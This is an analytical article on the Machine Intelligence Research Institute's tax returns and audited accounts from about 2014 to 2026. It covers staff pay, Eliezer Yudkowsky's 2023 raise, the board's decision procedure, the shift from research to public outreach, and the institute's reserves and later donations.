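MIRI hired rapidly after receiving the 2017 money, and other wages more than quadrupled in three years. Other wages and total spending both fell after the much larger gifts of 2021, so a lack of money was not limiting MIRI's size by then.

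### What MIRI was hiring people to do

The programme descriptions in the returns help to explain this. In 2013, according to Timelines Wiki, the institute changed its mission to making sure that the arrival of AI smarter than humans would be good for the world. It also announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research. The full version of the mission allowed it to build such an AI itself "as necessary".

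According to the description for 2014, MIRI released 14 technical papers and reports, hosted eight visiting researchers, published 54 interviews with experts and launched MIRIx, a programme of more than ten research groups elsewhere. It was also cutting outreach to free resources for research. In 2015 it cut outreach further, hired four research fellows and ran six summer workshops. It spent $309,926 on conferences and meetings that year, more than it spent on its officers.

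Growth slowed in 2016. According to MIRI's IRS return for that year, the research team had doubled in 2015, and the institute wanted to integrate the new people and write up a backlog of results. It said its biggest result was Scott Garrabrant's work on logical inductors, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Research accounted for 92% of programme spending, and outreach for the rest.

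The description had changed by 2018, the first year Kmett appears in the table. MIRI said it was continuing its existing agenda while speeding up work on new directions, including "seeking entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and ways to make parts of an AI's thinking transparent. It described progress on these directions and their "supporting infrastructure" as steady and significant. That infrastructure may be part of why MIRI wanted expensive programmers. The description lists three publications, including *Embedded Agency*, about AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, but gives no count of papers.

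The 2022 description is shorter and lists no publications. MIRI wrote that its core research team was still making progress on its main agendas "while research leadership searched for new promising research directions". A new team was to work on a machine learning agenda that Soares sponsored. MIRI also expanded the Visible Thoughts Project, an effort to collect stories annotated with the reasoning behind them, for use in training AI.

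The description may be shorter because MIRI did less research, published less of it, or put less effort into the form. The 2014 and 2015 texts describe a group that knew what it wanted to study and needed people to do it. In 2022, MIRI's leaders were looking for something new to work on. MIRI ended that year with $23.8 million in net assets, and three of its employees earned more than any officer.

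## What changed in the filings from 2023 onward?

Malo Bourgon replaced Nate Soares as head of MIRI in 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky became chair of the board that year, and his pay tripled to $573,477. MIRI put public communication ahead of technical research. In both 2023 and 2024, it spent about $5 million more than it took in.

The figures for individuals end with 2024 because ProPublica does not list the 2025 return, which was due by mid-November 2026 with an extension.

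### The new posts

Gretta Duleba (2023) wrote in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* that MIRI had moved towards "broad public communication" and that technical research was no longer its top priority, at least for the foreseeable future. Duleba, a former engineering manager at Google, had recently joined to run communications.

Bourgon had managed much of MIRI's daily work for years while Soares concentrated on strategy and research, so the change partly made their titles match the work they already did. MIRI tried the arrangement from February 2023 and made it official in June. Soares called it "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo", but also wrote that morale had been low and that he had not seen many hopeful paths for MIRI. Growing public concern about AI had since created new political possibilities, and Soares thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

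The table gives each person's reportable compensation.

| Person | Post from 2023 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Chair and head researcher | $188,233 | $573,477 | $599,970 |
| Malo Bourgon | Chief executive | $146,510 | $149,883 | $241,531 |
| Nate Soares | President and board member | $166,575 | $206,615 | $236,614 |
| Alexander Vermeer | Deputy chief executive and chief operating officer | Not listed | $142,398 | $195,717 |
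| Jimmy Rintjema | Treasurer and chief financial officer | Not listed | $0 | $0 |
| Blake Borgeson | Secretary and board member | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Edwin Evans | Board member (chair until 2023) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Anna Salamon | Board member | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $0 in pay reported for Rintjema, MIRI's finance chief, is misleading because MIRI probably pays Rintjema as a foreign contractor. The returns are also unreliable for dating the leadership handover. They list Soares as president from 2021, but according to Duleba he moved from executive director to president as part of the 2023 changes.

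Duleba wrote that MIRI made Yudkowsky chair because his views already strongly influenced its strategy. His titles on the earlier returns, director and secretary, didn't show this influence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget to fund such research.

Bourgon is not on the board. MIRI prefers to keep the word "director" for board members, so his title is chief executive rather than executive director. (Luke Muehlhauser had been an exception.) Bourgon answers to a board that includes two of MIRI's senior staff, Yudkowsky and Soares.

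### Yudkowsky's raise

Yudkowsky's pay rose by $385,244 in 2023 and by another 5% in 2024. In 2022 he earned 13% more than the head of MIRI. In 2024 he earned about two and a half times as much as Bourgon, and roughly $122,000 more than Bourgon and Soares combined. He was also the best-paid person at MIRI for the first time since 2017.

Bourgon's promotion made little difference to his pay at first. His pay rose by 2% in 2023, when Soares still earned 38% more. In 2024 it rose by 61%, which put him $4,917 above Soares.

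Yudkowsky's higher pay was probably a new salary rather than a one-off payment, since it lasted for two years. Schedule J of the 2024 return also gives his reportable pay as a single figure and shows no separate bonus. The 2023 amount is consistent with a $600,000 salary that started in late January, just before the trial of the new leadership, but equally consistent with a slightly lower salary for the whole year.

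He does not seem to have earned it by working longer hours, since Civic Intelligence lists him at 60 hours a week in 2022 and 40 from 2023. The drop may only reflect a change in how MIRI filled in the form, because the 2024 return lists every paid person in the table at 40.

In 2024, Yudkowsky earned only $68 more than MIRI had paid Edward Kmett in 2021, the year it received its largest gifts.

Yudkowsky's salary is high for the field. Ryan Kidd, who works at the research training programme MATS, collected pay figures for officers and best-paid staff at AI safety and related organisations in *Ryan Kidd's quick takes*. The most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000, less than a third of Yudkowsky's. Kidd found that organisations of similar size often paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles, and guessed that this was mainly because some had more funding. According to Civic Intelligence,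 MIRI's top officer pay for 2024 was higher than at 93% of US charities with $10 million to $25 million in assets.

### How the board decided

The board votes on officers' pay without the members who have a conflict of interest, so Yudkowsky should have been absent when the board he chairs set his salary. If Soares also withdrew, Borgeson, Evans and Salamon made the decision.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists Borgeson and Evans among the larger donors.

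In 2022 MIRI described the salary data behind these decisions as covering similar jobs at similar organisations, which closely follows the wording of the tax rules. In 2024 it called the data "industry salary comparison data". If the industry is AI, $600,000 is much easier to justify than it would be by comparison with other small charities. The return does not name the industry, the organisations or any of the salaries.

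The procedure also protects MIRI legally. When a charity meets the three conditions in MIRI's compensation policy, the IRS presumes that the pay is reasonable unless it can show otherwise. But a donor can learn very little from the procedure about why the board chose this figure.

Neither Yudkowsky, Bourgon nor the board seems to have publicly explained the raise. A staff member, replying to a comment on *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, wrote that MIRI does not publish "concrete and exhaustive lists of outputs and budget" because it wants the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one.

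### The argument over $600,000

The salary became a public issue through a dispute about the financial motives of MIRI's critics. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's case for extreme danger from AI. The three run Mechanize, a company that openly works to speed up AI. When their essay appeared on the EA Forum, a commenter suggested that they had a financial motive. Another replied that the same charge would apply to MIRI, since Yudkowsky and Soares would probably lose their jobs if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low.

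Yudkowsky's salary is a weak explanation for how he came to his views, since he held them for many years while earning much less. One of the essay's authors, who had good reason to welcome the accusation, also rejected it and guessed that Yudkowsky could easily earn $600,000 doing something unrelated to AI risk. The salary could still make it harder for him to change his mind now. Yudkowsky answered that he had already changed MIRI's public mission sharply twice, in 2001 and in the early 2020s, and had kept his job.

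One commenter believed that a donor had asked for the high salary so that Yudkowsky could afford to declare AI risk a minor problem and close MIRI. Yudkowsky replied that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, but not through MIRI. As he understood it, the gift was partly meant to make him "freer to speak my mind or change my mind", after years in which he had been "not paid very much at all". The commenter then corrected the claim. The gift therefore does not explain the salary and, if anything, makes it less necessary to protect his independence.

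Defenders compared Yudkowsky's pay with pay at AI companies. One wrote that a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies severe risks, starts at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. The same commenter gave $450,000 as the top of the range for a senior researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and thought $600,000 was reasonable for someone with 20 years of experience. Others objected that these salaries are very high compared with almost any other research job, particularly one that people think of as altruistic.

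Another criticism was that the salary could damage Yudkowsky's credibility with people who might otherwise support AI safety, and that a salary below $250,000 would not. This is harder to answer because it does not depend on his motives or on what he could earn elsewhere. The comments give it some support. One reader was "mind blown" that Yudkowsky "pays himself that much", although MIRI says its board sets his salary.

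Another commenter said they would have given away everything above Soares's salary, and thought anyone as worried about AI as Yudkowsky should do the same. Critics made a similar complaint in 2011 about a salary of $95,550.

### Researchers and two unexplained amounts

The returns list these employees who were not officers. A dash means that the person was not listed that year.

| Employee | 2023 | 2024 |
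|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | $179,782 | $296,735 |
| Benya Fallenstein | $239,954 | $239,947 |
| Jason Gross | $233,628 | – |
| Lisa Thiergart | – | $219,947 |
| Gretta Duleba | – | $199,959 |
| Peter Barnett | $196,142 | – |
| Vivek Hebbar | $185,272 | – |
| Abram Demski | – | $169,915 |
| Duncan Sabien | – | $167,269 |
| Robert Bensinger | $159,950 | $159,868 |

Five of the six people on the 2023 list were research fellows, and the sixth, Bensinger, worked on communications. Two of the newcomers in 2024 were managers MIRI had hired for the new strategy, Duleba for communications and Thiergart for research, but the 2024 return lists both only as "Employee". Gross, Barnett and Hebbar are not on the 2024 list, though their 2023 pay would have qualified them, so each probably left, worked part of the year or took less pay.

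Garrabrant also had $222,834 in other compensation in 2024, up from $26,856 the year before, and Demski had $132,111. Counting these amounts, they were the second and third best-paid people at MIRI, ahead of Bourgon.

The amounts can't all be ordinary benefits, because they total $354,945 and MIRI spent only $310,624 on benefits for its entire staff. They also don't look like deferred pay that MIRI still owed at year-end, because apart from its office lease it owed only about $111,000. MIRI may have paid the money into an outside retirement plan and counted it as salary, or someone may have made a mistake on the form. The unexplained $20,000 difference in Soares's benefits makes a mistake more plausible. MIRI described no severance or special arrangement for anyone on the schedule.

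### From research to policy and publicity

Yudkowsky said in the EA Forum argument that the strategy changed because he had concluded in the early 2020s that technical work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) would not be finished in time. MIRI then mostly turned to warning people.

At first MIRI still introduced itself as a research group. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, told a US Senate forum on AI in November that MIRI studied "the technical challenges involved in making smarter-than-human AI systems safe". About a month earlier, Duleba had announced that such research was no longer the top priority.

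The 2024 return describes a different kind of research called "technical governance", meaning technical questions that matter for regulation, such as how countries could check that others were keeping to an agreement on AI. The team's three listed publications covered that problem and the limits of tests for dangerous AI. The communications team explained the risks to policymakers and the public, and the return lists media appearances, including *PBS News Hour*.

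MIRI's stated purpose is out of date. In the 2024 return, it still includes building a smarter-than-human AI "as necessary", and a note in the audited accounts for 2025 describes MIRI's work as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

The audited accounts show how the money moved:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3,249,353 | $1,759,293 |
| Outreach | $1,758,514 | $3,804,017 |
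| Research as a share of programme spending | 65% | 32% |

Research made up 92% of programme spending in 2016. Its share has since fallen, but the fall understates how much MIRI's work has changed, because much of what MIRI now calls research is about policy.

MIRI probably spent some of the extra outreach money in 2025 on promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Soares published that year. Its advertising spending rose from $250 in 2024 to $350,309, and its income from book sales and royalties rose from $6,272 to $377,593. MIRI also spent $988,832 on contractors for outreach and $1.84 million on outreach salaries, compared with $1.28 million on research salaries.

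Lobbying, which on the form means trying to influence legislation and is narrower than policy work in general, was a small part of the new strategy. MIRI reported no lobbying expenses in 2022, $232,701 in 2023 and $56,933 in 2024. The 2024 amount was about 12% of what the tax rules allowed it to spend on lobbying.

Yudkowsky's pay tripled in the year MIRI changed direction. That change and his position as MIRI's best-known public voice may have influenced the board, but the timing is the only evidence for this. His new title was head researcher, although MIRI was making research less of a priority.

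### Living on old gifts

MIRI received $595,907 in contributions in 2024, about $4,000 less than it paid Yudkowsky. But it was barely asking for money. It had not run a fundraiser since 2019, and it spent $22,430 on fundraising in 2024. It received more from dividends and interest ($619,340) than from donors.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $1,598,557 | $1,200,992 | $595,907 |
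| Expenses | $5,329,275 | $6,882,810 | $6,508,701 |
| Deficit | $3,422,384 | $5,019,766 | $4,973,788 |
| Net assets at year end | $23,759,962 | $19,657,902 | $15,242,215 |

Reserves from earlier gifts, mainly those of 2021, covered the deficits. Yudkowsky's raise accounts for only a small part of the deficits. If his salary had stayed at its 2022 level, the 2024 deficit would still have been about $4.6 million.

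MIRI had $15.2 million left, but it could not freely spend the $6.3 million that donors had restricted, nearly all of it until a later date. The remaining $9 million would have covered about 17 months at the 2024 rate of spending. The time restriction ended in 2025, which released $6.1 million.

Spending rose 18% in 2025, to $7.7 million. The deficit still fell, from $4.4 million to $3.1 million on the auditors' figures, which count unrealised investment gains as income. Total salaries fell 10%, which could mean fewer staff or lower pay. The accounts do not show whose pay changed.

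### The gifts of 2026

MIRI set out to raise $6 million in December 2025. It raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, more than half of them new, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, added $1.6 million in matching money. This was MIRI's largest fundraiser ever, but the $3.4 million total was well short of the target. At least $1.1 million of it must fall in the 2026 accounts, because donations and grants for all of 2025 came to only $2.3 million.

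Two much larger gifts followed in early 2026, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The anonymous donor may be the cryptocurrency investor whom MIRI added to its list of largest contributors that year, but MIRI does not say so.

MIRI said the new money roughly tripled its reserves. The audited accounts suggest they grew to closer to two and a half times their starting level, since the gifts and the fundraiser added $16.3 million to about $10.5 million. MIRI may have been using a narrower definition of reserves.

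MIRI can afford several more years of spending at its 2025 level, and it says it is now more confident about hiring. Bourgon was still in charge in August 2026, according to MIRI's *Malo Bourgon* page.
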